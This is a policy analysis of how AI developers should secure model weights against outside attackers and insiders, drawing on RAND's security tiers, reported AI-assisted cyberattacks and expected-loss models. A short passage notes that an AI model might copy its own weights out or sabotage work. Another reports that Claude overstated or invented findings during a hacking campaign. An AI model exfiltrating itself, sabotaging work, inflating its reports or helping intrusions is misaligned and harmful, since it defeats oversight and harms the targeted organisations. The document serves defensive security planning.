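A company should therefore set its controls according to what each person can access, and assume that insiders have more backing when outsiders would want the model more. If a model is valuable enough to attract an intelligence service, everyone who can reach its weights needs to work under controls that would stop a researcher the service had recruited, even if it has recruited none of them. This approach also gives the company less reason to suspect staff because of their nationality or family.

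### Rules for staff and for the people in charge

The EU's Code of Practice requires a security goal that covers insiders, and it distinguishes them by their access. Its list of measures includes background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control them. Under the Code, developers should also check training data for tampering and train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

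These measures are modest compared with those at RAND's higher levels. A background check may reveal a problem in someone's past, but not that an attacker recruited them two years after they joined. The Code doesn't specify how much outside help the insider might have, or set a separate standard for executives. A developer can choose to defend against a recruited researcher, but it could instead describe its insider as a disgruntled employee and design its protections for that case.

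In its 2026 recommendation on automated research, Anthropic asks developers to make an argument that covers insiders as senior as the chief executive, so the recommendation extends to the bottom row of the table. This goes well beyond the ASL-3 promise, but Anthropic recommends it to the industry without committing to it.

It also matters who judges the argument. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and one other officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees aspects of the company's safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. That makes it harder for executives to be the only judges of their own work, but a reviewer can't stop an executive from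 misusing a model in the months before the review.

Employees may be the first to notice such misuse, but some insider controls could make it riskier for them to report it. At level 4, RAND's study suggests monitoring staff, reviewing what they publish and requiring them to disclose relationships. These measures can expose a spy, but an executive with something to hide could use them to find a whistleblower. The study includes whistleblower protection from level 2. A company that adds the stricter controls needs to make sure staff can still reach the board or a regulator without going through the people they are reporting.

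The EU Code also counts AI models as possible insiders, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. An internal coding assistant can be a risk even if it does neither, because it can have wider access than any single employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it could reveal secrets to staff who aren't allowed to see them.

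## What happens to the tiers when AI helps the attacker?

In 2024 RAND measured attackers partly by headcount, money and time, because an operation with more of these could usually do more. AI models weaken this link between resources and capability by doing work that used to take skilled staff. Attackers can get this help from the same models that developers are trying to protect.

Suppose a developer meets SL3 by securing a new model well enough to stop crime syndicates, which RAND puts in OC3. Some syndicates then jailbreak the model, or download an open one that is nearly as good, and use it in their next attacks. Those syndicates can now do more than any syndicate could when RAND's experts scored the attacks, so the developer may fall below SL3 even though its defences haven't changed.

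Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, later warned that AI models would make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used the 2024 headcounts and budgets in July 2026.

### Which attributes can AI replace?

AI agents replace labour most directly. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of its hands-on work. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

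AI also supplies some expertise. Anthropic found that people who direct such attacks may not understand the networks they break into, and leave the details to the model. But Cisco found that the most capable models still worked best with experienced security testers in a well-run organisation, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

Attacks can also take less time. One criminal group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Such speed weakens defences that rely on attackers being slow, such as SL1's two-week deadline for installing updates, but it doesn't help against delays the defender imposes. An attacker with a thousand AI agents still has to wait out SL4's 24-hour hold on code changes, and a cap on outgoing data slows the agents as much as it would slow a person.

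An attacker who hires fewer people needs less money, and some attackers don't pay for the AI. Anthropic traced a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys.

AI is less useful for infrastructure. It can set up rented servers, but it can't give a gang a government's power to intercept communications or the access an intelligence service has built up over decades. It also can't protect a gang from arrest the way a government can protect its own hackers.

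Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, 15 involve physical access, human intelligence or unusual access to data and networks, such as wiretaps. Most of these require a person or a device in the right place, so AI can do less of the work, but it can still make some of them easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, although they seemed unable to do basic technical work without it. They wanted salaries to fund weapons programmes, but similar help could get a spy hired at an AI company.

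### A syndicate with fewer people

An operation at the OC3 limit has ten professionals, several months and $1 million. If it lasts five months, the group does 50 person-months of work. Suppose, using invented prices, that each professional costs $15,000 a month, which leaves $250,000 for servers, tools and bribes, and that AI agents cost $1,000 for each person-month they replace. Suppose also that the agents take over 80 percent of the work, the low end of Anthropic's estimate for the espionage campaign.

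| Attribute | Without AI | With AI doing 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 2 |
| Duration | 5 months | 5 months |
| Pay | $750,000 | $150,000 |
| AI | $0 | $40,000 |
| Servers, tools and bribes | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $440,000 |
| Prior access | None | None |
| Help from a state | None | None |

The headcount falls by 80 percent but the cost by only 56 percent, because AI doesn't make the servers or the bribes cheaper. The operation now has two people, which is close to OC2's limit of one, but its budget is 44 times the OC2 limit. A company that treated it as OC2 because of its headcount might not prepare for bribes.

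The syndicate might save less than this if it has to check the AI's work. In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting logins that didn't work. If the syndicate spent an hour checking for every four hours of work that AI replaced, it would need four people and $590,000. Anthropic's estimate may also be too high, because the company could see only what the espionage group did with Claude.

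The syndicate could instead keep all ten people and attempt a larger operation. If AI did four-fifths of the work, the group could complete 250 person-months of work in five months, at a cost of $1.2 million. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. To match that in five months, the syndicate would need AI to do about 96 percent of the work. It would still lack a state's legal protection and existing access.

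### Attacks on record

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own users. The final case in the table comes from *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters.

| Date | Attacker | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reported August 2025 | A lone extortionist | At least 17 organisations in about a month; demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000 |
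| September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Spring 2026 | A lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Reported September 2026 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 targets; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Reported October 2026 | A Chinese-speaking hacker | More than 1,200 websites targeted, more than 100 breached |

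In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. CyberScoop reported that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

These cases don't support such a broad conclusion. Most of the attackers had many targets and could move on from any that kept them out. On RAND's scale, even a skilled hacker's untargeted attacks can rank as low as OC1. The cases show that one person can now attack many organisations at once, but not that one person can defeat SL3 security at a particular company. Anthropic also picked these cases as its most notable, and even they relied on familiar kinds of attack. People still selected the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole.

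The group with the undergraduates is harder to dismiss because it may have found more than a dozen zero-days in a month, and RAND's experts associated large supplies of them with states. Anthropic calls the findings "possible" zero-days, although the group used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws. One member had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so AI seems to have extended skills the group already had.

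*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model helped, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

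Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of methods an attacker used was no better a predictor. The espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

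Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In addition, their score measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether its attacks would succeed. So skill could still matter a great deal against a well-defended AI company.

### The restricted release of Mythos

None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos. Guru and colleagues describe an early version, Mythos Preview, as a sign that models can find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic had not fully released Mythos by April 2026 and tightly controlled information about it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026). Under Project Glasswing, the company studied the offensive abilities of its most capable model so that it could design safeguards before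 offering the model more widely.

Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected open models and Chinese developers to match Mythos's cyber abilities in six to 12 months. Counted from April 2026, that would be between October 2026 and April 2027.

Cost probably does little to limit who can use such models. AISI allowed 100 million tokens in some of its tests. At $15 per million, those tokens would cost $1,500, which is more than an OC1 attacker's budget but well within OC2's. Even at $100 per million, they would cost $10,000, or 1 percent of an OC3 operation's budget. An attacker might need many such runs, and would still benefit from experienced staff.

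OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month, argues against limiting such models to a few approved partners. OpenAI reasoned that criminals already benefit from less capable models and will use whatever they can get, so defenders need better tools quickly. It offers vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions, with stricter vetting for more dangerous abilities. OpenAI later planned similar limits for Astra, so the two companies are closer in practice than this argument suggests.

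While a developer restricts access to a model, most attackers can't use it. But the restriction also gives attackers more reason to steal the weights, and a thief could then use the model to attack another AI company.

### Cathedral's 12 hours inside Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays researchers to find flaws. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software, and Yildirim writes that they took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not accessed users' conversations, source code or model weights.

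The 12 hours don't include the several days that Anthropic said the researchers had already spent failing to break into its own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

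Both companies have reasons to present the results in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic wants customers to trust its security. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data.

The intrusion is hard to place in a tier. A few days of work suggests OC1, but Cathedral had raised $160 million, and the press accounts don't include how many people or how much computing power it used. How much closer the agents got to the model weights is also unclear. Salary details and internal messages could help an attacker decide whom to bribe or trick, but the attacker would still have to get past the controls on the weights.

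### Older methods and better defences

Attackers can still steal billions of dollars mainly with older methods. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft depended more on patience and people than on AI agents, and Binance's own use of AI gave the thieves another way in.

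Defenders benefit from AI too. OpenAI uses its models to look for flaws in its code and suspicious activity on its network, and Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to analyse data from the espionage campaign. Attackers who use a commercial model also risk exposure, because its developer can watch for misuse. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. It could not have monitored a group running an open model on its own machines in this way.

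Nevo expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, who often have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and coordinate before they can use it on critical systems. Even a short delay could matter if attackers use AI to make more attempts. If a syndicate has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a company with one attempt, and AI lets it make five independent attempts for the same effort, its overall chance rises to almost 10 percent. To bring that back to 2 percent, the company would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 0.4 percent.

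### Dating, re-scoring and redefining the tiers

The easiest remedy would be to put a date on each tier definition. "OC3 (2024)" would mean ten professionals with the tools available in 2024, so a company that claimed to stop them would not be claiming to stop ten professionals with the AI of late 2026. Readers could see from the date that a claim was old, but not how much stronger attackers had become. A company could also keep using an old date because the old standard was easier to meet.

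RAND could address this by re-scoring attacks regularly. Suppose AI raised the OC2 score from 1 to 2 for four attacks that currently become feasible at OC3. Under RAND's rule, defences against those four would then start at SL2 instead of SL3, so companies at SL2 would know what to add.

A full review would cover 190 scores, one for each combination of attack and tier, and expert panels take time to assemble, so RAND could review attacks on software and logins every six months and armed break-ins less often. The risk ratings of Anthropic's banned accounts changed a great deal in half a year, so a review every two years would probably be too slow. But some defences, such as a redesigned data centre, take years to build. Frequent re-scoring would work best for measures that a company can change quickly, such as update deadlines and login rules.

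New scores also need better evidence than another round of opinions. Nevo proposes that American security agencies stage realistic attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. These exercises would test defences against the most capable states. A developer could learn about the lower tiers more cheaply by giving two security testers the best available AI and a few months to attack the company's systems. If they did as well as a ten-person team used to, the company would know that team size was no longer a good guide to what attackers can do.

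Defining tiers by what an operation can do would solve more of the problem. An OC3 operation might be one that can find an unknown flaw in common business software within a few months and pay an employee for access, but can't rely on a government to protect its members. Ten people without AI or two people with it could meet that description. The Defense Science Board's boundary between using known flaws and finding new ones is also based on capability, and it still makes sense even though AI lets more groups cross it.

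Security specialists would need new terms for some of these abilities. Guru and colleagues could match all 13,873 of their observations to ATT&CK, a widely used database of attackers' methods, but it had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack and decides what to do next. Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE, which maintains the database.

Defining tiers by ability makes it harder to tell which attackers belong in each one, a problem that RAND's budgets and headcounts partly avoid. A company can picture a ten-person gang, but it may not know which gangs can find zero-days this year, and states keep their best abilities secret. Each definition would therefore need a dated estimate of who can meet it, which could change while the definition stayed the same for years.

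Companies that cite RAND's scale in their policies would also have to specify which edition they mean. If RAND strengthened SL4 because of AI-assisted attacks, Anthropic could read its own recommendation of security near SL4 as meaning either the new measures or the 2024 list.

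## How should required protections grow from tier to tier?

A company that wants to stop stronger attackers needs more protection, but it can't work out how much more to buy just by ranking the attackers. Each step up RAND's scale costs more than the last, and the higher steps also slow down the company's researchers.

### Keep everything and double the layers

RAND's levels are cumulative because strong attackers still use simple methods. An intelligence service has no reason to use up a rare zero-day when an old, unpatched flaw will work. A company that adopts SL4 measures such as isolating its weights, but neglects software updates, therefore doesn't get SL4 protection.

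RAND also increases the number of independent security layers, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers are independent if the flaw that defeats one doesn't help an attacker defeat the next. RAND calls for so many because states may hold large stocks of zero-days and have abilities years ahead of public knowledge, so a company has to expect some layers to fail.

If an attacker has a chance *q* of defeating each of *n* independent layers, its chance of defeating all of them is *qⁿ*. The table shows how high *q* can be before this overall chance exceeds 1 percent, as the number of layers doubles.

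| Level | Layers | Chance of defeating each layer | Chance of defeating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| SL4 | 4 | 32% | 1% |
| SL5 | 8 | 56% | 1% |

Eight layers could hold off an attacker who defeats any single layer more than half the time. But real layers often share a weakness. If the attacker has a 2 percent chance of controlling an administrator who can switch off every layer, the attacker's overall chance of success can't fall below 2 percent, however many layers the company adds.

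Higher tiers also make it harder for a company to run its systems. At SL4, a company has to shrink the exposed parts of its system until its staff can check what remains thoroughly, often by hand. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the product running, so engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. They also agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones contributed most to security. A company that can't implement a whole list therefore has little guidance on what to leave out.

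### Weighing protection against harm

RAND doesn't specify which level a particular model needs. One way to decide is to add the cost of each level to the harm it would fail to prevent:

*total cost = cost of protection + the sum, over all tiers, of (attempts × chance of success × harm)*

Better protection costs more, including in lost productivity, but lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. The best level of protection has the lowest total of yearly protection costs and expected yearly harm from all tiers of attacker. A tier's expected harm is its number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success.

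The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. To bring that down to 2 percent, the company would have to cut the chance for each attempt to about 0.02 percent.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If 100 attackers all rely on the same flaw, and there is a 2 percent chance that the flaw exists, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still only 2 percent. Most real cases probably fall between this and full independence. But amateurs and criminals make far more attempts than states do, so a defence against them has to be more reliable per attempt.

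The next table applies the formula to the theft of one model's weights, using only invented figures. In this example, an OC5 operation happens once every 20 years, which gives 0.05 attempts per year.

| Attackers | Attempts per year | Chance at SL2 | Chance at SL3 | Chance at SL4 | Chance at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| OC3 | 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
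| OC4 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| OC5 | 0.05 | 90% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| **Expected thefts per year** | | **1.445** | **0.50** | **0.085** | **0.015** |

If every theft does the same harm, the total yearly costs in billions of dollars are:

| Level | Cost of protection | Total if a theft does $1 billion of harm | Total at $10 billion | Total at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 144.6 |
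| SL3 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 5.2 | 50.2 |
| SL4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | **2.4** | 10.0 |
| SL5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | **7.5** |

The best security level rises with the harm a theft would do. On these figures, moving from SL2 to SL3 pays for itself once that harm reaches about $160 million. The move to SL4 pays for itself at about $3.1 billion of harm, and the move to SL5 at about $64 billion. Each later step needs roughly 20 times as much harm to justify it as the step before, because it costs more and prevents fewer thefts.

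The harm may also depend on the thief. Suppose a model mainly helps novices build weapons. A gang that published the weights might do $10 billion of harm, while a state that kept them secret might do only $1 billion. The total would then be about $1.2 billion at SL3 and $1.6 billion at SL4, so SL3 would be the better choice. If every theft did $10 billion of harm, SL4 would be better.

A company may also choose a lower level than society would want. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm that a compromised system could cause. If a theft does $10 billion of harm and the company bears a tenth of it, SL3 is cheapest for the company even though SL4 is cheapest for society as a whole. This is a strong argument for having someone other than the company set the requirement.

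The model is crude. It overstates the losses at SL2 because it counts each theft in full, although a second theft of the same weights would probably do less harm than the first. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although good security may discourage some attackers. The least certain inputs are the abilities of OC4 and OC5 operations and the losses from a catastrophe, and these inputs matter most at the top of the scale.

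### Google matches abilities to levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) weighs similar considerations qualitatively, matching five dangerous abilities to security levels and giving reasons for each. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest edition Google DeepMind listed in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

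| What the model can do | Recommended level | Reason for strong security | Reason to stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help low- to medium-resourced attackers cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a leak could be highly damaging | Those who gain most are unlikely to be as capable at theft as OC3 groups |
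| Help with cyberattacks that cause severe harm | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | Misuse could cause harm on a large scale | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI development substantially | SL3 | A thief could progress faster to more powerful models | The gains come from whole systems and workflows, not just the weights |
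| Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon build far more powerful AI | None; Google accepts substantial costs to innovation |

Google added SL2+ to the scale. It combines SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. These measures include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and mock attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers. Until April, Google recommended only SL2 for the first three abilities. Nevo had criticised an earlier version of the framework, arguing that SL2 would stop opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders.

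The new measures address the attackers that RAND places in OC3, but Google calls the result SL2+ rather than SL3. It associates SL3 with further measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone and to stop data from leaving. A model at SL2+ therefore has some protection against crime syndicates, but Google doesn't claim that it can likely stop them.

All five levels are recommendations for the whole industry. Google can accept a lower level for its own models if their security at least matches that of other models with similar abilities or risks, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It has also added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These thresholds have no recommended level, and Google only has to judge its security adequate.

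### Are the people who gain most poor thieves?

When Google raised the security level for weapons to SL2+, it kept its 2025 claim that the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be good at stealing it. The claim is mostly sound for direct theft. Someone who needs help with basic laboratory methods probably doesn't lead a team of ten experienced hackers. That person would also find it easier to jailbreak the model or download an open one than to break into Google.

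This argument can be weaker for well-funded groups, because they can hire the hackers they lack. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost nearly 70 times the budget limit for an OC3 operation. RAND also lists well-resourced terrorist organisations among the attackers in OC3, so a group that wants a weapon can also be able to pay for a theft.

The claim also leaves out novices who get the weights after a gang leaks them, although Google wants strong security because of the harm leaks could do. Suppose SL3 would cut a gang's yearly chance of stealing the model from 3 percent to 1 percent, and a gang with the weights has a 60 percent chance of selling or publishing them. Moving to SL3 would then lower the yearly chance of such a leak by 1.2 percentage points. If the move cost $100 million per year, it would pay for itself if the average leak did at least about $8.3 billion of harm.

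Whether a leak would do that much harm depends on how often leaks would lead to attacks. If one leak in 100 did, the attack would have to cause about $830 billion of damage to justify the cost, compared with $83 billion if one in ten did. Google's argument covers only who would carry out the theft. It could also reasonably argue that leaks would rarely lead to attacks, particularly if open models already offered similar help.

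### SL4 against a state's top priority

For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic names thieves backed by top-tier states as a threat but recommends security only roughly at RAND's SL4. RAND meant SL4 to thwart most of those states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones, and a model this powerful would be a top-priority target.

A system that stopped 80 percent of standard operations would thwart "most" of them, but the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeded would still be about 67 percent.

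One defense of Anthropic's wording is that it leaves out attackers bound by credible industry-wide safety rules. If the leading states were bound by such rules, SL4 might be enough against everyone else. Until they are, the same wording points to SL5.

A state whose own developers were almost as advanced might also gain little from a theft. But the most practical argument for accepting SL4 is that nobody has built SL5, so recommending that developers wait for it could amount to recommending that they stop. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason, but its plans include ambitious research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it doesn't consider SL4 sufficient in the long run.

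Google also recommends SL4 for AI that can fully automate its research teams. In their March 2026 draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues instead present a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, because hostile states would have strong reasons to steal the technology or to stop a rival from having it.

The expected-loss model helps explain the disagreement. In the first example, leading states mounted one OC5 operation every 20 years, and moving from SL4 to SL5 was worthwhile only if a theft would do at least $64 billion of harm. If states mounted one every year, that threshold would fall to about $13 billion. The choice between SL4 and SL5 therefore depends heavily on how much a state wants the model.

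A clearer recommendation would make SL5 the goal for automated research and SL4 a temporary minimum. Developers that stopped at SL4 would then have to acknowledge they had no strong argument that their protections would stop a determined leading state.

### Security that takes years to build

A company can't wait until a test shows that its model needs SL5, because some of the protections take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues so focus on the slowest parts, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and preparing the organisation. They want leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

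The draft shows why the work takes so long:

- **Network.** Model development, training and internal use take place on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in even more isolated enclaves, each within a single building. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.
- **Buildings.** Sites follow rules that the US government uses for rooms where people handle its most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against leaking signals.
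- **Chips.** AI chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or physically attacks the hardware. Current commercial designs fall short. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to make their requests while a chip is still at an early stage of design.
- **Staff.** Five levels of vetting and monitoring depend on what each person can reach. Only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they have to work in pairs.

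Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether any encryption equipment can secure long-distance links against a state, or whether developers can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned.

Suppose a secure site takes three years to build and a company's model will need it in two. If the company starts building now, the model will be inadequately protected for one year. If it waits until the model needs the site, the gap will be three years. If the site is already built and takes six months to activate, the gap shrinks to six months, though even that may be too long if a rival state already knows what the model can do.

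The target date may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the ability could arrive a year before the protection. On its project page at the Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says that without a change of course, AI will likely reach the threshold for automated research before anyone achieves SL5.

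### A national sprint

Nevo proposes a government-led programme of two to three years to develop the missing tools. The White House would coordinate it across defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies. Like the SL5 standard, the programme is meant to give the country the option of SL5, leaving the decision on which systems must use it for later. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress.

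Much of the work would adapt what governments already know or fund. Agencies could share tamper-protection technology for hardware, which the United States has sometimes kept to itself. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that critical programs behave as intended. Agencies would also help companies screen staff, as American nuclear rules already provide for, and speed up security clearances so that more people in industry could see classified warnings.

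The most expensive part is a secure data centre. Nevo would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

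Building in stages reduces the risk of wasting money, because the government could stop before spending most of the budget if the pilots showed that a secure site was unworkable. But each stage takes time, and the full-scale sites might not be ready within the two to three years of the sprint.

### What would it cost, and who would bear it?

Google repeatedly gives harm to innovation as a reason to avoid higher levels. Slower research can cause losses, for instance by delaying medicines or better defences. The expected-loss model can include these losses in the cost of protection, though estimates of them vary widely.

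A company can lower the cost of the strictest protections by applying them to fewer models. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model that automates AI research to create more and more of its value inside the company rather than through sales to customers. Such a model needs few outside connections, so isolating it would lose the company less revenue than isolating a popular chatbot. Isolation would still make researchers' work less convenient, but RAND suggests that software interfaces for using the weights without copying them could considerably reduce the inconvenience.

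Google believes its recommended security levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them, because a thief who can't steal one developer's model weights may steal another's. If four companies have equally capable models and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 34 percent.

| Companies that improve their security | Chance of theft at each improved company | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
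|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 34.4% |
| One | 1% | 27.8% |
| All four | 1% | 3.9% |

One careful company lowers the overall chance by 6.6 percentage points, while all four together lower it by more than 30. Google is therefore right that most of the benefit comes from joint action, but acting alone still helps. It helps most when the careful company is ahead of the others, because a thief then can't get the same abilities elsewhere.

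Google's willingness to match the security of similar models could make the problem worse. If two companies each justify weak security by pointing to the other, neither has a reason to improve. A rule that applied to all leading developers would remove that excuse and the competitive disadvantage of spending more on security. One country's rule would not bind developers elsewhere, which is one reason Anthropic calls for governments to harmonise their rules.

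Even a company that accepts the cost may be unable by itself to stop a leading state. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems as most important, better sharing of threat information second, and partnerships between governments and companies sixth. These partnerships would pay for protection that no company could justify commercially.

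In the expected-loss formula, deterrence reduces the number of attempts, while shared intelligence and joint investment reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. A company can do little to threaten a foreign government with consequences, so it depends almost entirely on its own government for deterrence.

Gekker and colleagues disclose conflicts of interest related to the ranking. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments to AI developers and governments and could profit if others followed the advice. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. Nevo helped write this paper, RAND's original study and the sprint proposal, so the three documents are not independent endorsements of government involvement.

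Government help has drawbacks. Deep vetting intrudes on employees' privacy and could exclude talented foreigners, and a government that owns the data centre gains power over what happens inside it. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a few models that a leading state would make top-priority targets than for the whole industry.

### One level or a separate one for each route?

A single overall level is easy to understand, and it suits theft of weights by outsiders, who need only one way in. But the strongest attacker a developer has to stop may differ for misuse, theft and insider threats. The table gives one possible set of targets for three kinds of model.

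| Model | Misuse | Theft by outsiders | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps novices make known weapons | A skilled jailbreaker who shares the method | A crime syndicate that might publish the weights | An engineer acting alone |
| Helps experts design new weapons | A well-funded expert team | A standard operation by a leading state | A researcher recruited by a state |
| Automates AI research and has no outside users | Hardly any outsiders, since they have no account | A top-priority operation by a leading state | Anyone up to the chief executive |

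One model can need the strongest weight security but almost no filters for the public, while another needs excellent filters but may not need a data centre that can withstand a foreign army. A single rating for both protections would either make a company pay for protection it doesn't need or hide a weakness in protection it does need.

Spending the same on every route can also waste money. Suppose a model's expected yearly harm is $2 billion through misuse, $300 million through theft and $200 million through insiders, and that each $100 million spent on a route halves the remaining harm from that route. Spending $100 million on each route prevents $1.25 billion of harm. Spending all $300 million on preventing misuse prevents $1.75 billion. After that, the next $100 million should go toward preventing theft.

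Developers have begun to treat theft of model weights, misuse of products and misuse by staff separately. Google uses security levels for the weights but judges the safeguards on its products case by case. It considers basic measures such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against its own staff misusing a model's weapons, cyber and manipulation abilities. Anthropic asks for a separate argument about insiders once AI can automate research.

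Separate requirements give a company three chances to choose a conveniently weak attacker. The routes also affect one another, so a company that plans for each one separately may overlook a new danger or pay for the same protection twice.

To limit these problems, a regulator could itself set the minimum attacker for each route and require developers to meet all three targets. It should not let a strong result on one route offset a weak one on another. Developers would still have to explain when they expected to face attackers stronger than the minimum and how long the extra protection would take to build.
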